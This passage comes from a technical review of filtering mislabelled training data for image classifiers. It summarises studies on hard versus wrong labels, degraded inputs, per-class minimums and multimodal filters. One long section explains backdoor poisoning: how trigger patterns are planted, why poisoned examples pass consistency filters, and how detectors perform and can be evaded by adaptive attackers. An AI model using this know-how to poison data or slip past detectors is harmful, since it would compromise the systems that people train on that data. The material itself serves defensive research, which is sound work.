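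Wrong labels complicate this, because the model cannot tell which one-off labels deserve to be memorised. Liu studied inputs with l appearances, each with its own independently noisy label. With two classes, a method called loss correction, which adjusts the training loss for known noise rates, pushes the model towards whichever label is in the majority. It therefore fails when most of the l labels are wrong. At a noise rate of 20%, the probability of this is

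| Appearances | Most labels wrong |
|---|---|
| 1 | 20% |
| 3 | 10% |
| 5 | 6% |
| 15 | 0.4% |

The harm from memorising wrong labels grows with l²/n² times the noise rate, according to Liu's bound. Wrong labels therefore do the most damage on common inputs, where they are also easiest to correct. On rare inputs they are hard to correct, but each one does little damage.

Liu's theorems cover methods that change the loss or soften the labels, not filters. Liu expects filters to have the same difficulty with rare examples, and writes that dropping such examples "is clearly hurting the generalization power". The lower bound supports this, because a model that never sees a one-off example will often misclassify similar examples later, and each such error adds at least τ₁ to the generalization error.

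### Hard examples and mislabelled ones

A high loss can come from a hard example as well as from a wrong label. *An Adaptive Data cleaning Framework for Noisy Label Detection* (2026) makes the same point about EL2N, a score based on the distance between the predicted probabilities and the given label.

On ordinary datasets, it is difficult to measure how often a filter confuses the two, because nobody knows exactly which examples are hard. Forouzesh and Thiran (2023), in *Differences Between Hard and Noisy-labeled Samples*, therefore built datasets in which they controlled both properties. They started from Tiny-ImageNet and made some of its 200 classes harder than others in one of three ways:

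- *Rare classes.* The easiest classes had 400 training images each and the hardest had 25.
- *Varied classes.* Every class had 400 images, but in the easiest classes these were 25 photographs and altered copies of them, while the hardest had 400 different photographs.
- *Images near a boundary.* They altered images to bring them closer to the class boundary of a strong classifier, stopping before its prediction changed.

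They then replaced labels at random, at rates from 0 to 40% depending on the class, so that about 20% of all labels were wrong. For each filter, the table gives the percentage of correct labels it kept in the hardest fifth of classes, then the percentage of wrong labels it removed.

| Score and cut-off | Rare classes | Varied classes | Near a boundary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final loss, median | 3%, 69% | 38%, 73% | 46%, 82% |
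| Share of passes that predict the given label, median | 0.3%, 88% | 41%, 90% | 59%, 99% |
| Average margin over training, median | 0.1%, 86% | 37%, 90% | 51%, 99% |
| Final loss, fitted bell curves | 57%, 10% | 66%, 34% | 79%, 22% |
| Loss summed over training, fitted bell curves | 12%, 52% | 69%, 63% | 70%, 97% |
| Divergence from the label and distance from similar examples, fitted bell curves | 73%, 30% | 50%, 41% | 67%, 38% |
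| Share of passes and centroid distance, fitted bell curves | 61%, 46% | 68%, 43% | 77%, 68% |

The first three filters were bound to lose many correct labels, because a median cut-off discards about half the data and only a fifth of the labels are wrong. But this does not explain why they kept 3% or less of the correct labels in the rarest classes, compared with 55–60% across the whole dataset. Filtering by the share of passes that predict the given label, which Sarfraz and colleagues call consistency, kept about one in 300 correct labels in those classes.

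The last filter in the table is Forouzesh and Thiran's own. It uses *centroid distance*, which measures how far the network's representation of an example lies from the average representation of all examples with the same given label. They measured it when training accuracy first reached 50%, because hard and mislabelled examples differed most around then. Hard examples of a class gradually moved closer together during training, while mislabelled ones often stayed apart because they looked different from the rest of the class. Centroid distance was the only score tested that increased with the noise rate but not with difficulty. The filter combines it with the share of passes, which identifies easy examples, to sort the data into easy, hard and mislabelled groups.

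In the rare-class dataset, the centroid filter and the summed-loss filter each kept about 25,700 of 31,000 examples. The centroid filter kept 61% of the hard examples with correct labels, compared with 12% for the summed-loss filter, and removed 46% of the wrong labels, compared with 52%. It did not have this advantage for the other kinds of difficulty. For varied classes, the summed-loss filter removed more wrong labels and kept about as many hard examples. For images near a boundary, the summed-loss filter removed 97% of the wrong labels, compared with 68% for the centroid filter, but kept slightly fewer hard examples.

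Forouzesh and Thiran then trained a new network on what each filter had kept:

| Filter | Rare classes | Varied classes | Near a boundary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of passes, median | 25.3% | 44.4% | 49.1% |
| Final loss, fitted bell curves | 31.1% | 42.9% | 44.9% |
| Loss summed over training, fitted bell curves | 30.3% | 45.6% | 50.7% |
| Share of passes and centroid distance | 34.9% | 45.4% | 49.8% |

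When some classes were rare, the filter that removed 10% of the wrong labels led to higher accuracy than the one that removed 88%, because the second filter also removed nearly all the examples in the rare classes. The test set weighted every class equally, so losing a rare class lowered accuracy more than it would have if the test set had the same class frequencies as the training set.

Centroid distance also works well on random wrong labels, because a frog labelled "truck" is far from the other trucks. A truck labelled "automobile" would be closer to its given class, and so harder to detect. On CIFAR-10 with human labels, about 9% of them wrong, the centroid filter still did best, at 89.9% against 89.4% for the runner-up. On a set of animal pictures with about 8% wrong labels, it was level with several other methods at about 83%.

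None of these filters compares perturbed views, so the study does not measure how many hard examples a consistency filter would lose. Rare examples are probably a problem for a consistency filter too, since predicting their labels depends on memorisation.

The same failure occurs in medical data. *Benchmarking Real-World Medical Image Classification with Noisy Labels* (2025) tested selection methods on skin lesion images with 20% instance-dependent noise. In two of the smaller classes, selection discarded all the correctly labelled images early in training, and accuracy was zero. The correct labels in those classes had higher losses than most of the dataset's wrong labels. *Calibration improves detection of mislabeled examples* (2025) warns that a minority group can disappear from a filtered dataset in the same way. When the group is small, this barely changes an average over all examples.

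### When a degraded input caused the wrong label

Annotators sometimes choose a wrong label because the picture is blurred or too dark, and a network may predict the same wrong label. Islam, Kristiadi and Milani (2026), in *Benchmarking Instance-Dependent Label Noise with Controlled Corruptions*, built the CILN benchmark to study such errors. They degraded each image in a known way, showed it to four networks, and used the prediction of one, chosen at random, as the given label. For example, lowering the contrast of a picture of a dog hides the fur, snout and ears, leaving a silhouette that looks like a black cat.

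The comparison is with an existing benchmark in which imperfect networks label undegraded images. The table gives test accuracy on CIFAR-10 after training on the *original* images with the resulting labels, so the degradation affects training only through the labels.

| Source of the wrong labels | Noise rate | Plain training | Co-teaching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imperfect raters | 47.8% | 63.3% | 65.8% |
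| Very low contrast | 47.3% | 59.1% | 42.8% |
| Moderate random pixel noise | 49.2% | 60.6% | 44.9% |
| Severe pixelation | 58.2% | 46.5% | 27.1% |
| Moderate frosted-glass blur | 64.6% | 41.2% | 21.4% |

At about 48% label noise, co-teaching was slightly more accurate than plain training when the errors came from imperfect raters, but about 16 points less accurate when they came from degraded images. When the networks trained on the low-contrast images, plain training reached 51.4% accuracy and co-teaching 22.1%. With pixel noise, the version of the images they trained on made almost no difference.

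DivideMix also did worse than plain training, but that result deserves less weight. It trailed plain training by 15 points even with only 11% label noise from imperfect raters, which suggests that the experimental set-up did not suit it.

At noise rates near 20%, co-teaching beat plain training for both sources of error. It failed under heavier degradation, when many classes start to look like a single class, which Islam and colleagues call an *attractor class*.

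| Source of the wrong labels | Attractor class | Increase in its share of labels | Share of its labels that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imperfect raters | Truck | 8 points | 38.8% |
| Very low contrast | Cat | 19 points | 26.2% |
| Moderate random pixel noise | Frog | 22 points | 24.1% |
| Severe pixelation | Truck | 20 points | 27.3% |
| Moderate frosted-glass blur | Frog | 30 points | 19.9% |

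If each class makes up 10% of the images, the pixel noise raises the share of "frog" labels to 32%, and about half of the wrong labels are "frog". With imperfect raters, the most common wrong label accounts for less than a quarter of the errors.

A calculation suggests why the small-loss rule fails here. Suppose that early in training, a network has learned only how common each label is. It gives "frog" a probability of 0.32 and each other class about 0.076, so the loss is 1.1 for any image labelled "frog" and 2.6 for the rest. A filter that keeps the half with the lowest loss will favour the "frog" labels, three quarters of which are wrong, and discard correct labels from the other nine classes. Islam and colleagues likewise conclude that concentrated errors can make wrong labels easier to fit than right ones.

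Networks labelled the benchmark, and people might still recognise a dog that a network mistakes for a cat. Mild degradation produced label distributions closer to human disagreement than severe degradation did, so the settings where co-teaching failed are the less realistic ones.

### What this means for a consistency filter

Islam and colleagues tested methods that select examples by loss, so extending their result to prediction consistency is an inference. Predictions on degraded views can also agree on a wrong label. Suppose an annotator labels a low-contrast photograph of a dog as "cat". A network may predict "cat" because of the silhouette, and predict it again after a blur removes more detail. Both predictions match the given label, so the filter keeps the wrong label with high confidence.

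In one version of the benchmark, Islam and colleagues kept only the images that all four networks had classified correctly before degradation, then measured how often the networks misclassified the degraded copies. A filter that compares the prediction on the degraded copy with the given label would reject correct labels at that error rate.

| Degradation | Correct labels that would fail |
|---|---|
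| Mild frost | 2.8% |
| Mild pixelation | 4.1% |
| Moderate elastic distortion | 10.1% |
| Moderate snow | 12.5% |
| Mild random pixel noise | 14.4% |
| Very low contrast | 43.7% |
| Moderate frosted-glass blur | 61.8% |

These were all easy images to begin with, so the rates for hard ones are probably higher.

Attractor classes make the losses uneven. In the full benchmark with moderate pixel noise, the model still classified about 77% of frogs and 48% of other images correctly, again assuming classes of equal size. A filter using this noise would keep most of the correct "frog" labels and discard about half of the other correct labels. If it relabels the examples that fail, it will change many of their labels to "frog".

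The class that predictions shift towards depends on the perturbation. On CIFAR-10, severe pixel noise often pulled predictions towards "frog" and blur often pulled them towards "cat". On handwritten digits, predictions tended to shift towards 8 under pixel noise and towards 2 under rotation. The network may therefore make the same mistake on several noisy copies of an image, which is another reason to mix kinds of perturbation. Comparing how often the network predicts each class on the original and perturbed images would reveal such a shift without trusted labels.

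### Keeping a minimum number per class

The most direct way to keep a filter from emptying a class is to set a minimum number of examples per class. *SEI-SHIELD* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) does this in a system that identifies radio transmitters by small flaws in their signals. It first trains a network without labels, so that wrong labels cannot distort the network's representation of the signals. It then scores each example by the share of its nearest neighbours that have the same given label, and keeps examples whose score passes a threshold. If this leaves a class below the minimum, the filter restores the highest-scoring examples it dropped from that class until the class reaches the minimum.

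Suppose a rare class has 25 labels, of which 20 are right, and the filter keeps only 2, both correct. If it must keep at least 15 labels per class, it restores 13 of the other 23. Even if the scores used to choose them are no better than chance, about 78% of the restored labels will be right. With ten classes and 20% noise, the earlier estimate of a label's value implies that dropping labels helps only if more than 55% of them are wrong. Restoring these labels is therefore better, although it leaves the rare class with a higher proportion of wrong labels than the rest of the dataset.

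In Forouzesh and Thiran's experiments, the filters that removed nearly all examples of the rare classes also led to the lowest accuracy on that dataset, which indirectly supports a per-class minimum. A minimum does harm if most of a rare class's labels are wrong, because it then restores mostly mislabeled examples.

Zhang and colleagues also try to restore hard examples from the discarded set. They train a simple classifier on the kept examples and restore a discarded one if the classifier predicts its given label with high confidence. Moderate confidence is enough if the example is also close to the average of its class. They repeat this for several rounds, so restored examples can help restore others. The minimum has to be applied first, because a classifier trained without any corduroy examples will never predict "corduroy" and so can't restore any.

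### Using more than one kind of evidence

An example may be hard to recognise from its image but easy to recognise from its text, such as a blurred photograph of waffles with a recipe that mentions a waffle iron. *Learning What to Trust in Multimodal Learning under Noisy Supervision* (Zou and Xia, 2026) presents a filter called REFINE for such data. It checks the given label against the network's representations of the text, the image and the two combined. In each representation, the label passes if the example matches its given class better than any other class. REFINE decides separately for each class which representations to trust, and it keeps an example if the label passes in at least one trusted representation.

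Zou and Xia tested REFINE on a dataset of food images with text, in 101 classes. Half the labels were wrong, and the errors came from classifiers that sometimes saw only the text or only the image. They counted a correct label as hard if its loss was above the median for the whole training set, and 11% of the correct labels were hard. REFINE kept 56% of these at its first selection. A filter that kept only examples with loss below the median would, by definition, have kept none of them.

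Of the hard examples that REFINE kept, 92% passed in exactly one trusted representation, usually the text or the image alone. If the filter had required passing in two, it would have kept less than 5% of the hard correct labels. Requiring agreement, as Lee and Chung's ensemble method does, removes more wrong labels, but it also removes examples with only one clear source of evidence.

Accepting a label on the basis of any single source also gives wrong labels more chances to pass. Compared with accepting all three representations for every class, choosing which ones to trust removed another 15.2% of the wrong labels that had passed and only 1.3% of the correct ones. Test accuracy rose from 84.6% to 85.1%, compared with 83.4% for the text alone and 80.6% for the image alone.

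REFINE kept 92.1% of the correct labels overall, while FINE, an older method that uses only the combined representation, kept 94.3%. But 88% of the labels that REFINE kept were correct, against 72% for FINE.

For an image-only dataset, the equivalent would be to combine prediction consistency with another measure, such as centroid distance. A correct "corduroy" label that fails the consistency check under blur might still be kept because the unblurred image resembles other corduroy images. No study described here has tested this combination.

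### Collecting extra labels for rare cases

Liu recommends collecting several labels for each rare example instead of dropping it. This addresses the underlying problem that one noisy label provides too little evidence. If annotators are wrong 20% of the time on a two-class task and their errors are independent, a majority vote over five labels is wrong about 6% of the time. Four extra labels for each of 1,000 rare images would require 4,000 annotations, a modest number for a dataset of 50,000. The classes with the lowest retention are a sensible place to look for these images.

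Annotators' errors are often correlated, especially on images that are themselves misleading. If five people label the same low-contrast photograph of a dog, several may call it a cat. A sharper copy of the photograph, or an annotator who knows where it came from, would then help more than another vote.

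## Poisoned examples that pass the test

Consistency filters are designed for labels that are wrong by accident. In *backdoor poisoning*, an attacker deliberately adds training examples containing a fixed pattern, the *trigger*, and usually gives them all the same label, the *target label*. For example, the attacker might put a small white square on pictures of trucks, dogs and ships and label them all "frog". A network trained on data that includes these pictures learns to predict "frog" whenever the square appears. Its accuracy on ordinary pictures barely changes, so a normal test set doesn't reveal the attack.

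An attack needs few poisoned examples. In *SCR*, Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested an attack that poisoned only 50 images, or 0.1% of CIFAR-100, and succeeded on more than 80% of test images with the trigger. In *SAGE*, Han, Atefi and colleagues (2026) cite a demonstration that an outsider could have controlled 0.01% of LAION-400M, a collection of about 400 million web images.

### Why a poisoned label looks right

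To fit an accidental wrong label, the network has to rely on details of a single picture, but a trigger appears in many pictures with the same label, so the network learns it like any other shared pattern. A trigger is also often a simpler pattern than an object such as a truck. *FLARE* (Hou, Luo and colleagues, 2024) reports that earlier defences relied on the loss of poisoned examples dropping to near zero early in training, while the loss of other examples was still high. The small-loss rule would therefore keep the poisoned examples.

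A consistency filter would also keep a truck image that has been poisoned with a white square and labeled "frog". If a mild blur or brightness change leaves the square visible, the network predicts "frog" for every view. These predictions match the given label with high confidence, which is the strongest reason to keep an example under this method.

The FLARE experiments included a version of CIFAR-10 in which 5,000 of the 50,000 images were poisoned. Under one severe perturbation, all the poisoned images counted as consistent, but only 19.4% of the others did. A filter that kept only consistent images would therefore keep all 5,000 poisoned images and about 8,700 others, raising the poisoned share from 10% to about 36%. Label filters normally use milder perturbations, so they would discard fewer unpoisoned images but would remove no more of the poisoned ones.

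### Multiplying the pixels

Some defences do the reverse and treat unusually consistent predictions as a sign of poison. *SCALE-UP* (Guo, Li and colleagues, 2023) multiplies all the pixel values of an image by 3, 5, 7, 9 and 11, capping them at the maximum. The score is the share of these five versions that the network puts in the same class as the original. If a picture with a trigger stays "frog" in four versions, it scores 0.8, while an ordinary truck that stays "truck" in only one scores 0.2. The method flags images that score above a chosen threshold. Guo and colleagues designed it to screen inputs to a trained model, but it can also score training images.

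Guo and colleagues support this with a theorem about a simplified network that predicts a weighted average of the training labels, giving more weight to training images closer to the input. As the number of poisoned images approaches the number of unpoisoned ones, this network predicts the target label for a triggered image no matter how much the image's pixel values are multiplied. Real attacks poison 10% of the data or much less, so this condition is extreme. Guo and colleagues extend the conclusion to networks that overfit the poisoned images, but the theorem as stated does not cover that case.

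Their experiments are better evidence. The average AUROC over six attacks was 0.928 on CIFAR-10 and 0.905 on Tiny ImageNet. Later tests of SCALE-UP in *Backdoor Secrets Unveiled* (Pal, Yao and colleagues, 2024) and *IBD-PSC* (Hou, Feng and colleagues, 2024) were less favourable. The table gives the AUROC on CIFAR-10.

| Trigger | Guo and colleagues | Pal and colleagues | Hou and colleagues (IBD-PSC) |
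|---|---|---|---|
| Small patch | 0.971 | 0.832 | 0.962 |
| Pattern that differs for each image | 0.945 | – | 0.942 |
| Slight warping of the image | 0.918 | 0.726 | 0.672 |
| Faint overlay | – | 0.503 | 0.644 |
| Faint overlay designed to evade detection | – | 0.331 | – |

The middle column is the most relevant to label filtering because Pal and colleagues scored training images. In the last row, the AUROC is well below 0.5, so the poisoned images were less consistent than the others.

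Unpoisoned images often have high consistency too. In the FLARE experiments, SCALE-UP flagged 31% of the images in an unpoisoned copy of CIFAR-10. On poisoned data, it flags unpoisoned images much more often in the target class than in other classes. Across eight attacks, Hou and colleagues found that it flagged 54–94% of the unpoisoned images in the target class, compared with 19–29% in the others. Dropping everything it flags could therefore remove most of the unpoisoned images in the target class. Guo and colleagues used 100 trusted images per class to adjust the scores for differences between classes, but this raised the average AUROC on CIFAR-10 only from 0.928 to 0.933.

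### Choosing which pixels to multiply

Pal and colleagues examined the images that SCALE-UP got wrong. Multiplying pixel values can erase a trigger. For example, if a patch has brightness 0.9 on a background of 0.6, doubling turns both white. An unpoisoned image can also look suspicious, because a dark object on a dark background can keep its shape at high multiples and so keep the model's prediction consistent.

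Their method, mask-aware scaled prediction consistency (MSPC), multiplies only the part of the image where the trigger seems to be. It first subtracts a small constant τ from every pixel, which delays the point at which the trigger turns white, and then applies a mask:

masked image = (image − τ) × mask.

The method multiplies the masked image by each whole number from 2 to 12. Each prediction that matches the original prediction counts as +1, and each mismatch counts as −1. The score is the average, so eight matches and three mismatches give 5/11, or about 0.45. The method flags any image with a score above zero.

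Nobody knows in advance where the trigger is, so the method alternates between two steps. It looks for a small mask that keeps the predictions for a set of suspect images stable under multiplication, then uses that mask to score all the images again and update the set of suspects. It needs no trusted images or hand-picked threshold. The table compares it with plain multiplication at a threshold of 0.5, with 10% of the training images poisoned.

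| Dataset and trigger | Plain: poison found | Plain: other images flagged | Masked: poison found | Masked: other images flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, small patch | 56.9% | 18.9% | 100% | 15.6% |
| CIFAR-10, faint overlay | 12.7% | 18.3% | 99.9% | 10.4% |
| CIFAR-10, slight warping | 43.9% | 18.5% | 87.9% | 11.3% |
| Tiny ImageNet, small patch | 95.5% | 6.7% | 100% | 0.6% |
| ImageNet (200 classes), faint overlay | 35.0% | 15.3% | 93.5% | 0.3% |

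The mask helps a great deal, but the remaining false alarms can still lower accuracy. When Pal and colleagues dropped the flagged images from CIFAR-10 and retrained, accuracy fell from 88–89% to 79–83%. Dropping 10–16% of the images at random should do much less harm. Accuracy probably fell so far because the method discards most of the target class, which makes up 10% of CIFAR-10. On the datasets with 200 classes, where one class is 0.5% of the images, the method flagged 0.3–0.6% of the unpoisoned images and accuracy hardly changed.

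A high detection rate does not guarantee that retraining will remove the backdoor. In the last row of the table, the method missed 6.5% of the poisoned examples, or about 0.65% of the training set, and the attack still worked on 89% of triggered images after retraining. With the warping trigger on CIFAR-10, the attack's success rate averaged 33% over three runs, but the spread suggests that it failed in two runs and remained almost fully effective in the third.

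### Amplifying the network instead

IBD-PSC, the method of Hou and colleagues, multiplies a network's parameters instead of the image's pixel values, because pixel values have a maximum and parameters do not. It changes the parameters in batch normalisation layers, which rescale the signals passing between other layers. The method makes five altered networks. In the first, the parameters of the last few batch normalisation layers are multiplied by 1.5, and each subsequent network has one more layer changed in the same way. An image is suspect if the five networks give the class predicted by the original network an average probability above 0.9. The method chooses how many layers to change in the first network by adding layers until the altered network misclassifies more than 60% of 100 trusted images.

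A theorem shows that if the signals in a backdoored network follow a mixture of normal distributions, amplifying one layer enough makes the network predict the target label for every input. Predictions for ordinary images then change from their original class, while predictions for triggered images stay the same because they were already the target label.

By this reasoning, real frogs should keep their label too, but the model's confidence in that label usually fell. The method flagged only 0.2% of real frogs for the small-patch trigger, but 69% for the warping trigger. The AUROC on CIFAR-10 was at least 0.97 for each of seven attacks. Hou and colleagues also used the method to clean training sets poisoned by three attacks. It found all the poisoned examples, and after retraining, the attacks succeeded less than 0.5% of the time.

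### Poison that is not unusually consistent

All these defences rely on the trigger being easier to learn than the real classes. The FLARE experiments show that whether this holds depends on how the attacker assigns labels. In an *all-to-one* attack, every poisoned example gets the same target label. In an *all-to-all* attack, the wrong label depends on the true class, and in an *untargeted* attack it is random. The table gives the share of poisoned images that each method found on CIFAR-10, as a range over seven or eight triggers.

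| Kind of attack | SCALE-UP | MSPC | IBD-PSC |
|---|---|---|---|
| All-to-one | 26–100% | 55–100% | 99.98–100% |
| All-to-all | 4–33% | 11–15% | 8–35% |
| Untargeted | 6–16% | 8–16% | 3–9% |

In the last two rows, SCALE-UP flagged 14–30% of the *unpoisoned* images, so it was often worse than picking images at random. After the network was retrained on the data SCALE-UP had cleaned, the all-to-all attacks still succeeded 42–90% of the time, compared with 56–93% without a defence.

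This may be because the trigger alone does not determine the label. In an all-to-all attack, the network has to recognise both the trigger and the true class, so anything that hides the object also changes the prediction. In an untargeted attack, there is no single label to associate with the trigger. Hou and colleagues found that in both cases the network's confidence fell by a similar amount on poisoned and unpoisoned images, so neither high nor low consistency can identify the poisoned ones.

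Whether poisoned examples pass the test also depends on the perturbation. Pu, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Mellivora Capensis*, found that poisoned images withstand perturbation better than clean ones, and used this to pick out a few images that were probably unpoisoned. They also describe an earlier defence that relies on the opposite observation, that poisoned images are more sensitive to transformations. Both findings can be right, since a blur may leave a trigger patch readable while a crop removes it.

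FLARE collects abnormal signals from all the network's layers rather than testing consistency. It then divides the training images into two clusters and discards the more tightly packed one. In its own experiments on CIFAR-10, with 10% of the data poisoned, it found at least 95% of the poisoned images in all but one of 22 attacks and flagged almost no clean images.

### Detectors in 2025 and 2026

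That success did not carry over to lower poisoning rates and other attacks. Yang and colleagues compared their own method, SCR, with eight detectors, mostly with 1–5% of the data poisoned and one target label. One of the eight, PSBD (2025), belongs to the consistency family because it measures how predictions shift under dropout. The table gives the average share of poisoned images found, then the share of other images flagged.

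| Detector | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Tiny ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| PSBD | 74%, 20% | 55%, 2.5% | 53%, 4.1% |
| FLARE | 41%, 10% | 53%, 1.1% | 33%, 0.3% |
| SCR | 99.7%, 2.0% | 99.9%, 0.4% | 99.8%, 0.2% |

The older detectors are less consistent across attacks than their averages suggest. On CIFAR-10, PSBD found all the poisoned images in an attack that added a small patch, but only 0.2% in an attack that left the labels correct. Each of the eight detectors missed most of the poisoned images in at least one attack on at least one dataset.

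SCR compares images with trusted ones instead of perturbing them. It rebuilds the network's representation of each training image as a mixture of trusted images from the same class, then subtracts the mixture. The remainder may be ordinary variation, but if the remainders of many images in a class point in the same direction, those images may share a trigger. SCR removed nothing from unpoisoned datasets. After it cleaned poisoned ones, the attacks' average success rate fell below 1%. Removing the same number of images at random from each class left that rate at 60–94%.

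SCR assumes a single target label, so its results don't cover all-to-all or untargeted attacks. SCR also used 30 trusted images per class, which is 300 for CIFAR-10 but 6,000 for Tiny ImageNet.

Trusted images are hard to obtain when the poisoned images have correct labels. An attacker can subtly alter real pictures of frogs and leave the label "frog" in place. Label precision is then 100%, yet the model still learns the backdoor. Han and colleagues cite a study in which professional annotators missed over 86% of such images. The same study found that several defences failed when less than 1% of their supposedly trusted images were poisoned.

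SAGE removes training images that resemble known poisons more than known good images. On CIFAR-10, it needs only 22 verified images: two good ones from each of the ten classes, plus two confirmed poisons. Against four backdoor attacks whose poisoned images are correctly labeled, it reduced the success rate from about 90% or more to between 13% and 46%, a large improvement but still not safe.

Attackers can also design backdoors to evade these tests. When Guo and colleagues trained a backdoored network to evade SCALE-UP, SCALE-UP's AUROC fell to 0.467, though small amounts of random noise then disabled the backdoor. *TED-LaST* (2025) reports that attackers can evade a test of consistency under image corruption. In *Test-Time Backdoor Detection for Object Detection Models* (2025), an attacker who knew about a similar test partly evaded it, but the attack became much weaker.

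### What to check when the data source is untrusted

The first question is whether anyone outside the project could have added or altered examples. If a known team labelled a fixed set of photographs, the main concern is accidental errors, and consistency is reasonable evidence that a label is correct. But when examples come from the web or an unknown supplier, one with high consistency may have either a correct label or a poisoned one.

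In that case, the search for poison should come before the label filter. Filtering first can discard the unpoisoned examples that a detector needs for comparison and raise the share of poison in what remains. No consistency test covers all the attacks above, so it makes sense to combine one with a detector that uses a different signal, such as SCR. The detector's trusted images should come from a separate source and cover every class. When the selection of verified images was unbalanced, SAGE removed between 1,500 and 2,200 good images, up from about 200.

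The examples with the most consistent predictions are also worth inspecting, though people normally skip them. In an all-to-one attack, the images labelled "frog" with the most consistent predictions may include trucks and dogs with the same odd mark. Sorting these images by supplier or website may show that they share an origin. Such a review can expose crude poison but not subtle changes to correctly labelled images, so an audit of the kept set cannot rely on checking labels alone.

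If the origin of some examples remains unknown and a backdoor would do serious harm, it is safer to leave those examples out, no matter how consistent the model's predictions on them are.

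## Checking a filter before using its output

Nobody knows the true labels of the examples a filter has sorted, so we have to estimate its mistakes. Four checks are useful, but each misses certain kinds of mistakes.

| Check | What it measures | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Swap some labels on purpose and count how many the filter finds | Share of wrong labels found | Real errors, which are often more plausible |
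| Inspect random samples of the kept, relabelled and dropped examples | Label precision and clean retention | Rare errors, and errors the reviewer also makes |
| Compare retention by class and subgroup | Uneven losses | Groups that nobody recorded |
| Retrain on the filtered set, the full set and a random subset | Effect on accuracy | Effects hidden by wrong labels in the evaluation set |

### Planting wrong labels

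A team could swap the labels of 500 of its 50,000 training examples, train the network and run the filter. If the filter drops or relabels 400 of the 500, it finds about 80% of errors of that kind. The team has to swap the labels before training. If the network has already memorised an image's original label, its predictions will immediately disagree with the new one, which makes the planted error too easy to find.

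Random swaps are also easier to find than human mistakes. Li and colleagues trained a network on photographs of 1,000 species with 40% of the labels wrong. Their detector found 97% of the wrong labels that named a random species but only 49% of those that named a related one. *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete* (2026) likewise reports that detectors did much worse on real errors than earlier work on artificial ones had suggested. It is therefore worth planting both random errors and errors between classes that people confuse, and counting the two groups separately.

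### The 2025 detector benchmark

Pickler and colleagues compared 25 methods of finding wrong labels in 17 combinations of dataset and noise. If a dataset had n wrong labels, each method flagged the n labels it ranked most suspicious. They measured the false negative rate, the share of wrong labels that a method failed to flag.

If 10,000 of 50,000 labels are wrong, the method flags 10,000. If it misses 720 of the wrong labels, its false negative rate is 7.2%. It must then also have flagged 720 correct labels, so 7.2% of the flagged labels are correct. Flagging 10,000 labels at random would give about 80% for both rates.

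The table compares three methods with the best result for each dataset. The "averaged margin" uses probabilities averaged over all training passes.

| Dataset and wrong labels | Loss at the last pass | Confident learning | Averaged margin | Best of all 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 20% random | 9.0% | 23.8% | 7.2% | 7.1% |
| CIFAR-10, 20% to one other class | 13.3% | 23.1% | 6.1% | 5.3% |
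| CIFAR-100, 20% to one other class | 49.3% | 44.6% | 17.7% | 17.7% |
| CIFAR-10, 9% human | 33.9% | 52.5% | 23.4% | 23.4% |
| CIFAR-10, 40% human | 15.8% | 27.8% | 12.6% | 12.6% |
| Clothing1M, 38% | 32.3% | 41.6% | 28.4% | 28.4% |
| Food-101N, 19% | 43.8% | 66.3% | 35.1% | 33.1% |

The averaged margin was best or close to it throughout, though methods that cluster the losses led on four of seven datasets of numerical or categorical records. The measure understates how well confident learning performs, because confident learning flags fewer labels than the measure requires and the rest are chosen arbitrarily. But even when both methods flagged the same number of labels on Food-101N, the averaged margin missed 40% of the errors and confident learning missed 68%.

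The benchmark assumes perfect relabelling. Pickler and colleagues argue that relabelling mistakes would affect all detectors equally and leave the ranking unchanged. That is doubtful if some detectors flag more ambiguous examples, where reviewers make more mistakes. The assumption also hides how many correct labels are lost when flagged examples are dropped instead of relabelled. On Food-101N, a filter using even the best method would discard one correct label for every two wrong ones. The benchmark left out methods that compare augmented views, so it doesn't show where a consistency filter would rank.

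### Inspecting random samples

Suppose a filter drops 5,000 of 50,000 examples and keeps the rest. A reviewer inspects 200 of the dropped examples, chosen at random, and finds that 30 had correct labels. That is 15%, so the filter lost about 750 correct labels. The standard error of the share is

√(0.15 × 0.85 / 200) = 0.025,

and a 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors each way, from about 10% to 20%. The number lost is therefore probably between 500 and 1,000. The Wilson interval, which is more accurate for small counts, gives 540 to 1,030.

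The kept set needs a sample too. If 4 of 200 sampled labels are wrong, then an estimated 900 of the 45,000 kept labels are wrong, with a Wilson interval of 350 to 2,260. The filter removed about 4,250 wrong labels, so it caught roughly 83% of all wrong labels, though anything from 65% to 92% is plausible. Errors are rarer in the kept set, so its sample should be larger than the removed set's. Even if the reviewer finds no errors in 200 labels, up to 1.5% of the kept labels could be wrong.

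A check of a filter should include the labels it accepts as well as the suspicious ones, because accepted labels can also be wrong. *SynthAVE* (2026) used language models to label products and other models to check the labels. It first estimated its accuracy at 92.6% by counting every label the models agreed on as correct. Experts then found some errors in a sample of those labels, which lowered the estimate to 90.5%.

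For each relabelled example, the reviewer should record whether the old label, the new label or neither is right, because replacing a correct label does more damage than replacing one wrong label with another.

Sampling intervals do not account for the reviewer's mistakes. Guo gave an annotator images whose true labels were known, and the annotator missed 4 of 14 wrong labels but flagged no correct ones. In the example above, suppose the reviewer accepts one in ten wrong labels as correct. If 170 labels were judged wrong, about 189 are actually wrong, and the sample contains 11 correct labels instead of 30. The estimated loss falls from 750 to about 280, well outside the interval. Mixing examples with known labels into the batch makes it possible to estimate the reviewer's error rate and correct for it, though 14 wrong labels are too few for a precise estimate.

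Models cannot yet reliably replace the human reviewer. Guo asked Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol to judge labels, and counted a label as wrong only if both models rejected it. This method found 47% of the wrong labels on random ImageNet images, but only 7% of the errors that the human annotator had found on ImageNet-A, a set of images chosen because a classifier got them wrong.

Reviewers also need written definitions of the classes. *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (Larson and Leach, 2026) describes a review in which seven volunteers checked 400,000 scanned documents in 16 classes over about two years and found 10.5% of the labels wrong. An earlier estimate from 16,000 training documents was 0.9 percentage points too low, about twice its sampling error, possibly because reviewers notice some patterns only after seeing much of a class.

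A consistency filter would miss one such pattern. Hundreds of the pages contain only a notice that the image is not available, and most of these are labeled "advertisement". All 45 classifiers that Larson and Leach trained on the original labels predicted "advertisement" for all 54 such pages in the test set. A person can see at once that the label is wrong, but testing the filter with randomly planted errors would never have revealed the problem.

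### Counting wrong labels from a trained model

The planted errors and the hand inspection can be combined to estimate the noise rate. Li and colleagues use the identity

share flagged = (noise rate) × (share of wrong labels found) / (share of flagged labels that are wrong).

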